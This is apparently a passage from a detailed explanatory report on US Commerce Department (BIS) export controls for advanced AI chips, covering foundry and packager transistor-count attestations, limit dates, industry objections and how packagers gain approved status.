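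According to 이, small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging routes. 이 describes the change as a response to Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia, which could have AI chips made in Taiwan or South Korea while keeping each chip below the transistor limit. BIS said more broadly that it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories in third countries. BIS did not say in its summary how often anyone had misused the packaging routes.

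The Commerce Secretary can extend the license requirement to other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. If the limits on designers follow the license requirement, as BIS's summary suggests, adding a country would also bar its unapproved designers from the packaging routes. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still revise it.

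### Where the presumption now matters

The November rule also reduced the number of shipments the presumption affects. In early 2025, a 3A090.a chip leaving a foundry or packager needed a license for any destination, even within the same country. If TSMC sent wafers to an ASE factory elsewhere in Taiwan, it had to overcome the presumption, use a license exception or get a license.

This worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published a day before the foundry rule. When BIS then revised the entry for 3A090, the line in its license table read "RS applies to the entire entry, except 3A090.a". RS means regional stability, the legal reason for the control. This wording excluded the chips that the requirement was meant to cover, although another section of the regulations still included them. In February 2025, BIS corrected the line to "RS applies to 3A090.a". It also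 explained that the worldwide requirement had applied since 31 January to chips covered by Note 1. Other 3A090.a chips still needed a license only for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

Three months later, BIS announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule remained in force, but its worldwide reach depended on a requirement the Diffusion Rule had created. Morrison Foerster writes that it was unclear from then on which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid. A foundry shipping a chip presumed to be controlled to Germany could have argued that it no longer needed a license, but it had little assurance BIS would agree.

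The November rule settled the question by removing the worldwide license requirement, along with several license exceptions and the controls on AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The presumption still applies to every covered chip that a foundry or packager exports, but it makes a practical difference only if a 3A090.a chip would need a license for that shipment. This is the case for:

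- destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5
- the five newly added countries, apart from exempt shipments to American-owned recipients
- companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country
- data centers that give such companies large amounts of computing power, if the exporter knows about this use

This moves some of the burden from foundries to packagers. TSMC no longer needs a license to send a Taiwanese customer's wafers to ASE within Taiwan, whatever the chip's classification. If ASE then ships the finished chips to Malaysia or China, ASE has to overcome the presumption. A foundry that sends wafers directly to a packager in Malaysia still has to overcome it itself.

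The change may also make indirect shipments easier. A packager in Taiwan can send a chip that is presumed to be controlled to an independent distributor in Japan without a license. The presumption does not bind the distributor, which can classify the chip by its actual performance before reselling it. This is harmless for an ordinary phone processor, but if the designer has understated the chip's speed, the distributor may pass on the error. The packager still cannot avoid the license requirement just by routing the chip through Japan, because US export rules treat goods that only pass through a country as an export to their final destination.

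### Three designers compared

Suppose designers in Taiwan, Singapore and China order similar driver-assistance chips for cars. Each chip performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 400, and contains 12 billion transistors and no HBM. TSMC makes the chips with a 7-nanometre process and ASE packages them in Taiwan. None of the three designers is an approved designer or on the Entity List, and each has its ultimate parent in its home country.

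All three chips fall under the presumption because of the manufacturing process, although their TPP is far below any limit in 3A090. The routes open to each company are different:

| Designer's location | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | All three routes | All three routes, but the designer route will require an application after 31 December 2026 |
| Singapore | Both packaging routes; designer route if BIS approves the company | Designer route only, if BIS approves the company |
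| China | Both packaging routes | None |

The Taiwanese company can become an authorized designer by agreeing to the foundry's reports, and its data sheet then clears the chip. It doesn't need that status, though, because ASE can attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That attestation still works after the November change, even if the chips are going to a carmaker in China. The end-of-year deadline will matter to the company only if it plans a larger chip. If its next chip has 40 billion transistors and a TPP of 1,000, it will be outside 3A090 but over the limit for packaging attestations in 2026 and 2027. The company would then need authorized or approved status to clear it.

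The Singaporean company could never be an authorized designer, because Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5. Under the January rule, this hardly mattered for a small chip, since ASE's attestation was enough. Now ASE must treat the chip as a 3A090.a product unless BIS approves the designer. ASE can still send the chips to a carmaker in Germany without a license, but it needs a license to deliver them to the designer's warehouse in Singapore.

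Approval would solve this, and the company seems to be eligible to apply. The eligibility rule covers companies that have designed any integrated circuit or have credible plans to do so. In explaining the January rule, BIS described applicants more narrowly, as designers that plan to produce at least one 3A090.a chip, and this company makes only car chips. Even if it is eligible, the company would have to go through a vetting process built around AI chips to sell a chip that is not an AI chip.

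The change affects the Chinese company most. It cannot get approved or authorized status because of where it is headquartered. Until November 2026, it could still have its car chip made at TSMC and shipped to China without a 3A090 license, because ASE could attest to the transistor count. (The same attestation would not have cleared Sophgo's order for the Ascend die, which had an estimated 60 billion transistors.) Now no evidence about the car chip can overcome the presumption, so ASE needs a license to deliver it to the company in any country.

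ASE is unlikely to get that license easily, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. An American exporter can therefore get case-by-case review for an H200 going to China. A Chinese-designed car chip shipped from a packager in Taiwan faces a presumption of denial, even though its TPP is about a fortieth of the H200's.

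## Counting the transistors in a package and attesting to the result

If a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, a foundry or packager can overcome the presumption only by showing that the finished package has few enough transistors. Since November 2026, this option has been closed to such designers in the countries of concern and the five newly added countries. The foundry or packager must use the "aggregated approximated transistor count", an estimate based mainly on die size that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined in its January 2025 rule.

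### The calculation

The packager estimates the count of each die with the method that BIS had already given foundries for Red Flag 19, then adds up the results:

Approximated transistor count of a die = transistor density × die area in square millimetres

Aggregated approximated transistor count = sum of the counts for all advanced logic dies in the package

Outside analysts put the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process at about 91 million transistors per square millimetre. A die of 150 square millimetres therefore counts as having 13.65 billion transistors. Two of these dies in a package bring the total to 27.3 billion, below the 2026 limit of 30 billion, but a third raises it to 40.95 billion, above the limit.

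The total includes every logic die that would fall under the presumption by itself. Memory dies do not count, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) normally add nothing. Logic dies from older processes with flat transistors do not count either, nor do interposers that contain only wiring.

The January 2025 definition covers the whole package, regardless of which foundry made each die. AMD's EPYC server processors of 2019, for example, combine eight 7-nanometre processor dies from TSMC with a 14-nanometre die from GlobalFoundries that handles memory and other connections. Each TSMC die measures 74 square millimetres, and the GlobalFoundries die measures 416. At densities of 91 million and about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, the TSMC dies count as 54 billion transistors and the GlobalFoundries die as 12 billion, for a total of 66 billion. Under Red Flag 19, neither foundry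 had to count the other's dies.

HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, may complicate the count because the bottom die of each stack is a controller made with a logic process. Samsung makes its own with a 4-nanometre process, and TSMC makes SK Hynix's with a 12-nanometre one. BIS wrote its definition before HBM4 went on sale, and a literal reading could include these controllers in the count.

### Counting from the design file

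The formula usually overestimates the number of transistors, because no designer can fill a whole die with the densest possible circuits. The processor die in Nvidia's A100 measures 826 square millimetres and is made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, so the formula gives 75 billion transistors. Nvidia puts the real number at 54 billion. BIS saw the difference as a safety margin, because if the estimate is below the limit, the real number will be too.

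For "edge cases", the foundry or packager can instead run standard design-verification software on the design file. Suppose a 7-nanometre die measures 350 square millimetres. The formula gives 31.9 billion transistors, which is over the limit. If the die has about the same transistor density as Nvidia's A100, the software would count about 23 billion and the package would pass.

BIS did not define an edge case. A company could therefore argue for using the design file even when the formula gives 50 billion transistors. BIS also described both methods as ways to count the transistors in a single die, so a packager could apparently use the formula for one die and the design file for another in the same package.

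### Which density to use

BIS did not include a list of densities with the formula, and foundries seldom publish exact figures. Outside estimates for TSMC's 5-nanometre process range from about 138 million to 171 million transistors per square millimetre. A 200-square-millimetre die counts as 27.6 billion transistors at the lower figure and 34.2 billion at the higher, so two packagers could reach opposite conclusions about the same package in 2026.

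Transistor density also determines how much silicon a package can hold before it reaches a limit set by BIS. The table gives the approximate total die area, in square millimetres, for each limit. The densities are rounded outside estimates for TSMC's processes, and the 5-nanometre row uses the lower estimate.

| Process | Transistors per mm² | 30 billion | 35 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
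| 16 nm | 29 million | 1,034 | 1,207 | 1,379 |
| 7 nm | 91 million | 330 | 385 | 440 |
| 5 nm | 138 million | 217 | 254 | 290 |
| 3 nm | 200 million | 150 | 175 | 200 |

At 16 nanometres, even the largest die a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres, has fewer than the limit of 30 billion transistors. At 3 nanometres, a die about one and a half times the size of a phone processor reaches that limit.

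The Ascend 910B die that TSMC made for Sophgo has a count of 60.6 billion transistors, well over every limit, and the two dies in an Ascend 910C have a combined count of 121 billion. If each die is about as densely filled as the A100's, a count from its design file would be around 44 billion, which is also over the limits. But 44 billion is below the 50 billion in Red Flag 19, so a foundry that used the design file under the earlier guidance might have found no red flag.

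### The limits and their dates

The count must be below 30 billion, or below a higher limit in certain years if the package contains no HBM. In billions of transistors, the limits are:

| Year the shipment is completed | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2028 | 30 | 30 on a literal reading |
| 2029 and later | 30 | 40 |

A package with 34 billion transistors and no HBM fails in December 2026 but passes in January 2027. With HBM, it fails on both dates. A package with 29 billion transistors passes in any year, with or without HBM.

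The limit depends on when a shipment is completed, so the same product can face two different limits. Suppose TSMC ships wafers in December 2026 to ASE's factory in Penang, Malaysia, for a package that will hold 34 billion transistors and no HBM. ASE finishes the packages in February 2027 and can then attest that they are below the limit of 35 billion. But the limit was still 30 billion when TSMC shipped the wafers, so TSMC would have needed a license or had to wait until January.

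BIS did not mention 2028. It set the limit at 35 billion transistors for shipments completed "in 2027" and at 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". The regulation and BIS's explanation of it use the same wording, so the omission is not a printing error in one passage. Read literally, the rule returns the limit for packages without HBM to 30 billion in 2028. The package with 34 billion transistors would pass in December 2027, fail in January 2028 and pass again in January 2029.

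BIS probably did not intend this. The other dates suggest that the limit rises by 5 billion every two years and that the 35 billion limit lasts through 2028. Later amendments do not appear to have settled the question. The February 2025 correction in the Federal Register (2025) dealt with the license table for 3A090, and BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule mentioned no change to the transistor limits. A packager planning shipments for 2028 should use 30 billion unless BIS confirms the higher figure.

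Even specialists have described the conditions differently. The law firm WSGR wrote in a summary that a foundry that packages its own dies must attest to two facts, the first being that the package either has fewer than 30 billion transistors or contains no HBM. But under Note 1 to 3A090.a, a count below 30 billion is enough by itself, and the absence of HBM matters only for the higher limits.

### What the packager states and how it knows

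An approved packager need only attest that the final package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or that it contains no HBM and is below the higher limit for that year. Note 1 does not require the packager to give the transistor count, the number of dies, the density it used or the chip's speed. BIS suggested in one sentence of its explanation that processing by an approved packager is enough to overcome the presumption, but Note 1, the binding text, also requires the attestation.

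A packager knows some of the facts first-hand. Its machines place the dies, so it knows how many go into each package. It also knows their exact dimensions, which it needs to cut the wafer and design the base, and it knows whether a package contains HBM because it attaches the memory.

The packager cannot readily see which manufacturing process the foundry used, because the transistors are far too small for the optical inspection equipment on a packaging line. It relies on what the foundry or customer tells it. If a customer describes three 7-nanometre dies of 150 square millimetres each as 16-nanometre dies, the count drops from 41 billion transistors to 13 billion. The packager therefore needs to confirm the process with the foundry, and BIS described the count as verifiable "through communication between foundry and OSAT".

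For a small package, the packager can avoid this dependence by assuming the densest process on the market. Published estimates for TSMC's 2-nanometre process reach about 313 million transistors per square millimetre, so a package with less than 95 square millimetres of logic has fewer than 30 billion transistors, whatever process the foundry used.

The design-file method makes the packager more dependent on other companies, because packagers normally receive the positions of a die's electrical contacts and not its full layout. The foundry or designer would have to provide the file or the resulting count. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the file, so the designer may be the only company able to provide the number. The packager would then be attesting to a figure from the designer, its own customer, whose word BIS did not want to rely on. If neither the foundry nor an approved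 packager can confirm the count, the presumption still applies.

The packager also relies on its customer not to have more dies added later. The attestation covers the "final packaged IC" (integrated circuit), but a customer could have another company combine the product with more dies in a larger package, and the first packager's count would then no longer describe the final product. Mounting several finished packages on one circuit board does not affect the count. BIS set the limit for each package, so a server can hold any number of packages that each meet the limit.

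### Why an attested chip may still need a license

The attestation removes only the presumption. The chip's classification still depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. BIS described the three routes as ways to make a customer's own statement about performance more credible, so that the shipment can proceed without a license application.

Suppose a package contains 25 billion transistors and has a TPP of 5,000. An approved packager can truthfully attest that the package is below the transistor limit, but the chip still exceeds the 3A090.a limit of 4,800, so the designer needs a license to sell it to China. A packager that knows the chip's real performance, perhaps because it also tests the chip, must also treat it as controlled. But a packager that has received a false data sheet and sees no red flags could ship the chip in good faith.

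A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors can still fall under 3A090.b, the paragraph for weaker chips. Nvidia's A40, a data center graphics processor from 2020, has 28.3 billion transistors, a TPP of about 2,395 and a performance density of 3.8. That density is too low for 3A090.a, but 3A090.b covers data center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A packager could use the design file to attest that an A40 has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but the exporter would still have to follow the rules for 3A090.b.

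### How well the count identifies AI chips

BIS argued that a package is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip if an approved packager confirms it is within the limit. Published specifications allow a rough test. The transistor counts below are the companies' figures, and TPP and performance density are calculated from the advertised speeds and die sizes.

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | HBM | TPP | Performance density | Meets 3A090.a limits |
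|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 21 | Yes | 2,000 | 2.5 | No |
| Google TPU v4 (2020) | 22 | Yes | 4,400 | Above 7.3 | Yes |
| Nvidia A40 (2020) | 28 | No | 2,395 | 3.8 | No |
| Nvidia L4 (2023) | 36 | No | 1,936 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 54 | Yes | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 (2024) | 80 | Yes | 2,368 | 2.9 | No |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 80 | Yes | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes |

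The V100 and A40 support BIS's claim, since both have fewer than 30 billion transistors and fall outside 3A090.a. The V100 also shows that "advanced" is relative. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, but the chip is now too slow for BIS to control under 3A090.

Google's TPU v4 is a clear counterexample. Google trained its PaLM language model on 6,144 of these chips, and each one meets the second test in 3A090.a but has only 22 billion transistors by Google's count. The area formula would probably still put the chip over the limit, as it does any 7-nanometre die larger than 330 square millimetres, though Google says only that the die is smaller than 600 square millimetres. The chip could pass under the design-file method if the software's count came close to Google's. Google is an approved designer and has little reason to use the packaging routes, but another designer could build a similar chip.

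The L4 shows how the higher limits weaken the test. It has slightly too many transistors to pass in 2026 or 2027. From 2029, it would be below the limit of 40 billion for packages without HBM if the packager used the design file to count them. The area formula gives about 40.6 billion, just over the limit, even with the lower density estimate for the 5-nanometre family. The L4 meets the performance limits of 3A090.a today and will still meet them in 2029 if BIS does not change them.

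Many chips that are not powerful AI processors also exceed the transistor limit. AMD's EPYC processor has about 40 billion transistors by AMD's own count, and Nvidia's H20 has as many as the H200 but less than a sixth of its TPP. Like Apple's M3 Max, these chips can use the designer route, because AMD and Nvidia are approved designers. An unlisted company in a country whose designers cannot become authorized cannot use that route for a large chip.

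Transistor count is a poor guide to speed because designers use transistors for different things. Each bit of fast on-chip memory typically takes six transistors, so one megabyte uses about 50 million transistors that do no calculations. Laptop and server processors also have many circuits for general computing, while an AI accelerator devotes much more of its area to multiplying and adding. The H200 has a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors and the TPU v4 about 200, compared with about 54 for the L4 and 30 for the H20.

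These ratios indicate what a customer could build just under the transistor limit. A chip with just under 30 billion transistors and the H200's TPP per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the first threshold in 3A090.a. Under the area formula, at a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre, the die could measure up to 217 square millimetres. At the H200's performance density, its TPP would be about 4,200, which still meets the second test in 3A090.a. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because memory connections and other supporting circuits do not shrink in proportion, but the second test requires a TPP of only 1,600, which leaves a large margin.

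BIS's claim is therefore reasonable for ordinary orders. Most packages below 30 billion transistors contain phone processors, network chips and similar products, and few designers would choose to make a data center accelerator that small. The claim is much weaker for a customer trying to evade the controls, who can design a chip to fit the limit. That customer would need nearly three chips with a TPP of 5,900 to match the performance of one H200, and links between packages are slower than links within a die. The limit makes evasion more expensive, but a package that passes can still be a useful AI chip.

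### Why BIS chose a count anyway

BIS wanted "objective, bright-line rules" because companies had asked for more detailed guidance on checking whether a chip exceeds the performance limits. A customer can lie about a chip's speed much more easily than about the size of its die, because the packager has the die and can measure it.

A foundry that does its own packaging is in the strongest position to attest to the transistor count. BIS wrote that such a foundry would know "definitively" whether the final package exceeds the limit and would not have to rely only on its customer. The foundry does know the number and size of the dies, and the process used for each die it made itself. For dies from another foundry, it depends on outside information about the process, as a packager does.

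BIS could have kept the simple count and closed some of the gap by setting a lower limit for packages with HBM. The TPU v4 would then have failed even with only 22 billion transistors. But catching every chip in 3A090.a would require a very low limit. At the H200's ratio, a TPP of 1,600 takes about 8 billion transistors, fewer than many phone processors contain. A limit of 8 billion for all packages would send many ordinary chips to the designer route or into license applications.

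### Industry's objections

In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) (SIA), whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, asked BIS in its comments on the rule to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors from the presumption. It argued that these chips were far below the level of concern and unlikely to be used for AI training. The exemption would have removed the paperwork for many small chips. But at the H200's ratio, 10 billion transistors give a TPP of nearly 2,000 on a die of about 100 square millimetres, enough to meet the second test in 3A090.a. SIA offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a connection between dies. This limit would reduce the risk of exempting chips that meet the test.

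SIA also asked for an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A foundry usually produces only a few hundred dies of each design this way and often ships them unpackaged. SIA argued that each die's transistor count is fixed by then, so there is little risk of someone packaging it into a more powerful chip. But a packager can still combine several finished dies, which is what concerns BIS. The small quantity is a better argument for the exemption. SIA suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. That is tiny compared with the more than 2 million Ascend dies, although a customer could return for further runs.

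In a narrower request, SIA proposed to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its manufacturing process and may send to a packager. The exemption would apply only if the chips are used only for that check and return to the foundry. The risk is low as long as they do return, since no customer receives them.

Another dispute is about what counts as a transistor. Chip layouts include "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help the foundry make the surrounding circuits evenly. SIA wanted BIS to exclude them and said that Note 1 gave no guidance. Under the accompanying technical note, companies using the design file must count "both active and passive" transistors, which may include dummies, but BIS did not define "passive". The difference can be significant. Intel reported 995 million transistors in the circuit diagram of its 2011 Sandy Bridge processors and 1.16 billion in the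 physical layout, about 17 percent more. Dummies make no difference under the area formula, which does not depend on what the designer put on the die.

SIA also questioned whether a company that only tests chips could make the attestation. It said only the company doing the packaging can check the transistor count, and asked BIS to exclude test-only companies from the approved list. Note 1 already limits the approved-packager route to chips that the approved company packaged, so a test-only company could not use it for chips that another company packaged.

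The most practical objection was that a foundry shipping wafers to an approved packager for an unlisted designer needs the packager's attestation before the package exists. SIA said the packager could not accurately attest to a final product it had not yet received, especially without technical details from the foundry. In practice, the packager has to attest to the planned design, which the customer could change after the wafers arrive. SIA asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packagers, which would delay the check until the finished chips leave the packager.

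BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions none of these changes, but the timing problem became less common when the worldwide license requirement ended. When wafers for an unlisted Taiwanese designer stay in Taiwan for packaging, ASE can now count the dies in the finished package before anyone needs its attestation. The problem remains for wafers that go directly to a packager in Malaysia.

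## How a packager gets and keeps approved status

A packager's transistor count can overcome the presumption only if the packager is on the approved list in supplement no. 7 to part 740 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named the first 24 companies in the January 2025 rule. Any other packager has to apply.

### The first 24 companies

BIS published only the companies' names. Sorted by their main business and home country, they are:

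| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Packaging, often with testing | ASE, Powertech and Raytek (Taiwan); Amkor and QP Technologies (United States); LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco (South Korea); Shinko Electric (Japan); Fabrinet (Thailand); HT Micron (Brazil) |
| Testing | Ardentec, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics and Sigurd (Taiwan); Doosan Tesna (South Korea); KESM (Malaysia) |
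| Foundries and other chip companies that also package | TSMC and UMC (Taiwan); GlobalFoundries, IBM and Intel (United States); Samsung (South Korea) |

The companies range from the giant ASE to QP Technologies, a small Californian firm that packages prototypes and short production runs. Several work mostly on products very different from AI accelerators. Steco and LB Semicon mainly handle display drivers, which control a screen's pixels, and HT Micron mostly packages memory.

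The test houses gain little from being on the list, because they cannot attest to chips they only test. Sigurd also does some packaging and can attest to the chips it packages.

A foundry needs the listing mainly for dies it did not make. If Intel packages a die that TSMC made, the foundry-packaging route does not apply, and Intel's attestation counts only because Intel is an approved packager.

BIS drew up the list by looking for packagers that already worked on advanced logic chips and had their headquarters outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries. BIS and the other export control agencies then vetted each one, using public information and the government's own. They considered the same factors as for approved designers, such as compliance history and doubts about ownership. BIS did not explain its decisions on individual companies.

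The BIS list omits some well-known Taiwanese companies. King Yuan Electronics tests many of Nvidia's AI chips, which makes it more prominent in this field than most of the test houses BIS chose. ChipMOS mainly packages and tests memory and display drivers, as do some of the smaller companies on the list. BIS did not say whether it rejected the two or never considered them. The omission probably affects them little, because King Yuan could not attest to chips that it only tests, and the presumption does not cover memory chips.

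### Changes since January 2025

The list of approved packagers appears not to have changed. A June 2025 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* includes neither King Yuan nor ChipMOS. In April 2026, the bureau amended only the deadlines for designers. On 17 November 2026, 이 still counted 24 approved packagers and named the same six South Korean companies as the first list.

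King Yuan and ChipMOS have very probably not joined the list, since no source reports any change to it. The newspaper's total of 24 doesn't prove this, because one addition and one removal would leave the total the same, and the newspaper could have taken the number from the original list.

HT Micron, KESM and Fabrinet seem to keep their approved status under the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), although they are based in Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, three of the five countries where BIS now sees a special risk of diversion. The rule amended the parts of the regulations that contain the list of approved packagers and the application procedure, but BIS's summary mentions no change to the list or the procedure. Morrison Foerster says the routes narrowed by the rule depend on the designer's location, not the packager's. HT Micron could still attest to a chip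 from an unlisted Taiwanese designer, but no longer to one from an unlisted Brazilian designer.

### Who can apply

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.16 Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved “OSAT” companies list* sets two conditions for applicants:

- Neither the company nor its ultimate parent may have its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The company must have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so.

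The condition on headquarters excludes JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian, the largest packagers in China, and their foreign subsidiaries. Tongfu owns most of a plant in Penang, Malaysia, that packages processors for AMD. The plant cannot become an approved packager because its ultimate parent is in China. It can still package AMD's chips, because AMD is an approved designer.

BIS's concern about pressure on companies based in D:5 countries might also apply to a packager elsewhere with a large Chinese shareholder. The bar does not cover minority owners, so officials have to weigh that risk when they review the application.

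A company headquartered in Vietnam or Malaysia can apply for approved status, even though exporting 3A090.a chips there generally requires a license. The eligibility rule excludes only Country Group D:5 and Macau, and Vietnam is in D:1.

BIS's explanation of the January rule describes applicants more narrowly than § 748.16 does. It refers to companies that plan to test, assemble or package at least one item that exceeds the performance limits of 3A090.a and comes from an approved designer. This is an odd description of the companies that need the status, because an attestation about transistor count is most useful for a smaller chip from a designer that BIS has not approved. Section 748.16 sets the binding conditions, and a company that packages only phone processors meets them.

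### What the application contains

The packager emails BIS a request for an advisory opinion, the procedure that companies normally use to ask how the export rules apply to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748* lists what the request must include:

- **Identity:** every name under which the company does business and the physical address of every location.
- **Ownership:** its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business or corporate ties to governments or armed forces.
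- **Chips:** the advanced logic chips it expects to handle, with their export classification, performance and known end uses.
- **Records:** how its record-keeping system will meet the requirements.
- **Undertakings:** a signed certification that it will comply with § 748.16, an acknowledgement that diversion is prohibited, and consent to on-site reviews by US officials.

The part about chips is harder for a packager than for a designer, because a packager usually gets performance figures from its customers. If the packager also tests the chips, it can check some of those figures. Otherwise, BIS approves the packager partly based on what its customers have said.

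The first 24 companies do not appear to have gone through this process. BIS wrote that it would conduct "supplemental outreach" to them to ensure continued compliance, but did not say that they had to file the same information or sign the same undertakings. ASE and Amkor, for example, may have been approved without giving the written consent to on-site reviews that later packagers must give. BIS may have obtained similar commitments from them privately.

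### How officials decide

The End-User Review Committee decides on applications. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and from other agencies where appropriate. The committee already ran the validated end-user programme, which lets vetted foreign companies receive certain controlled goods without individual licenses. BIS adopted that programme's review process for packagers. The committee must vote unanimously to approve a packager, so a single department can keep one off the list, but it needs only a majority to remove a packager already approved.

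The committee may consider any relevant information. Section 748.16 names six factors:

- whether the applicant has engaged only in appropriate end-use activities
- its compliance with US export controls
- whether officials need to visit before approving it
- its ability to meet the requirements of being on the list
- its ability to guard against the misuse and diversion of computing resources
- its relationships with US and foreign companies

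The committee also considers the export controls of the applicant's home country and how far that country supports international export control agreements. Taiwan is not a member of the main agreements, but it has its own export controls, and nine of the first 24 companies are Taiwanese.

Some of these factors suit a data center better than a packaging plant. A packager does not normally have computing resources to misuse, but it could divert dies or finished chips. None of the six factors directly addresses how well a company can count transistors or confirm which manufacturing process a foundry used, although the attestation depends on both. The committee could examine these skills as part of the applicant's ability to meet the requirements, but BIS has not published a technical standard for them.

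### What approval and refusal mean

Approval lets foundries rely on the packager's attestations for chips it packages. As with designers, a refusal does not change the packager's existing status, and it does not make the company ineligible for licenses. BIS said it did not want to discourage companies from applying.

A packager that BIS has refused to approve can still work on advanced chips if the designer's data sheet clears them or the shipment needs no license. It is at a disadvantage when an unlisted designer wants a small chip sent to a country where 3A090.a chips need a license, because only an approved packager can clear that chip by counting its transistors.

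The only public sign of a successful application is a new name on the list, and BIS does not say whether it will announce refusals. The list still has 24 names, which could mean that no one has applied, that BIS has refused every applicant or that applications are still pending. BIS extended the designers' deadline in April 2026, partly to give itself more time to process their applications, which suggests that reviews can be slow.

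### Keeping the status

Approval has no expiry date, but an approved packager must ask BIS to change its entry if its name or control changes. It must also ask to be removed if it dissolves or can no longer comply with the rules for approved companies.

Officials typically approve corrections of clerical errors, but they review a change of ownership under all the criteria for a new applicant. Shinko Electric, for example, was half owned by Fujitsu when BIS published the first list. In March 2025, a group led by the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation succeeded in its takeover bid. Shinko was still on the list in June under the same name. A new Japanese owner is unlikely to worry the committee, but a sale to a Chinese company would make Shinko ineligible.

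Information in an application also counts as a continuing statement of fact. The packager must promptly report any material change to the committee, even while its application is pending. For example, if a packager told BIS that it had no military customers and later took one on, it would have to report the change.

This duty may be weaker for the first 24 companies. It applies to changes "relating to the request", and a company that never filed a request has no earlier answers to correct. Such a company must still tell BIS about a change of name or control, but § 748.16 does not clearly require it to report a new joint venture or plant. If it later requests a change to its entry, the continuing duty would cover the information in that request.

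Section 748.16 requires packagers to keep documents about the application itself, and BIS's general rules set the retention period at five years. Foundries file the quarterly reports on authorized designers, so an approved packager does not have to file regular reports on the chips it has attested to. BIS reserved the right to impose reporting requirements on approved packagers that raise national security or foreign policy concerns.

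Any member of the committee can propose removing a company. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a listing "entirely or in part". A partial suspension could presumably exclude one plant while leaving the rest of the company approved. Section 748.16 does not list specific grounds for suspension, require advance notice or cover chips already in production. If ASE lost its status while packaging chips for an unlisted Taiwanese designer, it could no longer use an attestation to ship them to Malaysia.

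A company can also ask to leave, and BIS will generally approve the request. The committee considers the company's reasons and compliance record, so a packager cannot necessarily avoid scrutiny by asking to leave.

### Whether a listing covers subsidiaries such as SPIL

The entry for ASE reads "ASE Technology Holding Co., Ltd." and does not mention its subsidiary SPIL. In its March 2025 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) noted that the rule does not specify whether an approved packager's subsidiaries are also approved, and asked BIS to confirm that all of them are.

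There is a strong practical reason to think the listings cover subsidiaries. ASE Technology Holding is a holding company whose subsidiaries do the packaging, so a listing that covered only the parent would cover almost no chips. Amkor's entry would have a similar problem, because foreign subsidiaries do its volume packaging outside the United States. BIS chose companies that were already working on advanced logic chips, so it can hardly have meant to approve the two largest packagers without their factories.

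Steco's entry, by contrast, suggests that a parent company's entry does not cover every subsidiary. Samsung owns most of Steco, yet BIS listed both companies, which would be unnecessary if Samsung's entry covered Steco. But BIS compiled the list by looking for companies that did this work, and it may have included Steco without considering who owned it. Steco also has a minority owner, the Japanese company Toray, so its case does not settle how BIS treats wholly owned subsidiaries.

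The application form requires new applicants to name their subsidiaries and give the addresses of all their locations, so the committee knows about them when it decides. But the published list does not include this information, so a foundry that wants to check whether SPIL is approved will find only the name of SPIL's parent. By contrast, the validated end-user list identifies the individual plants that may receive goods.

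SPIL's plants in Taiwan are very probably covered, since ASE's listing makes little sense otherwise. But a foundry that relies on this inference bears the risk of being wrong. BIS could remove the doubt by adding "and subsidiaries" to the list.

### Whether it covers plants in mainland China

Several approved packagers have factories in China. Amkor runs a large one in Shanghai. ASE sold four of its Chinese plants in 2021, but SPIL still has one in Suzhou. Intel packages chips in Chengdu, and Samsung has a packaging plant in Suzhou.

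On the foundry-packaging route, the foundry must package the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Neither BIS's explanation of the January rule nor Note 1 to 3A090.a, as BIS corrected it in February 2025, sets this condition for approved packagers. Note 1 requires only that an approved company package the chip. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also gives a location limit for foundries but none for approved packagers.

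The difference could be deliberate. A foundry can use its own route without government approval, so BIS may have intended the location limit to substitute for vetting. BIS trusts approved packagers because officials have already vetted them. The committee can also consider a company's Chinese plants before approving it, and could later exclude a plant by revoking part of the listing.

But TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC are both foundries and approved packagers. If an approved packager can attest to chips from a Chinese plant, these companies could use the approved-packager route to avoid the location limit on the foundry-packaging route. The limit would then matter only for foundries that are not approved packagers. BIS probably did not intend this, since its reason for trusting a foundry's attestation was that the foundry itself did the packaging outside the countries covered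 by the limit.
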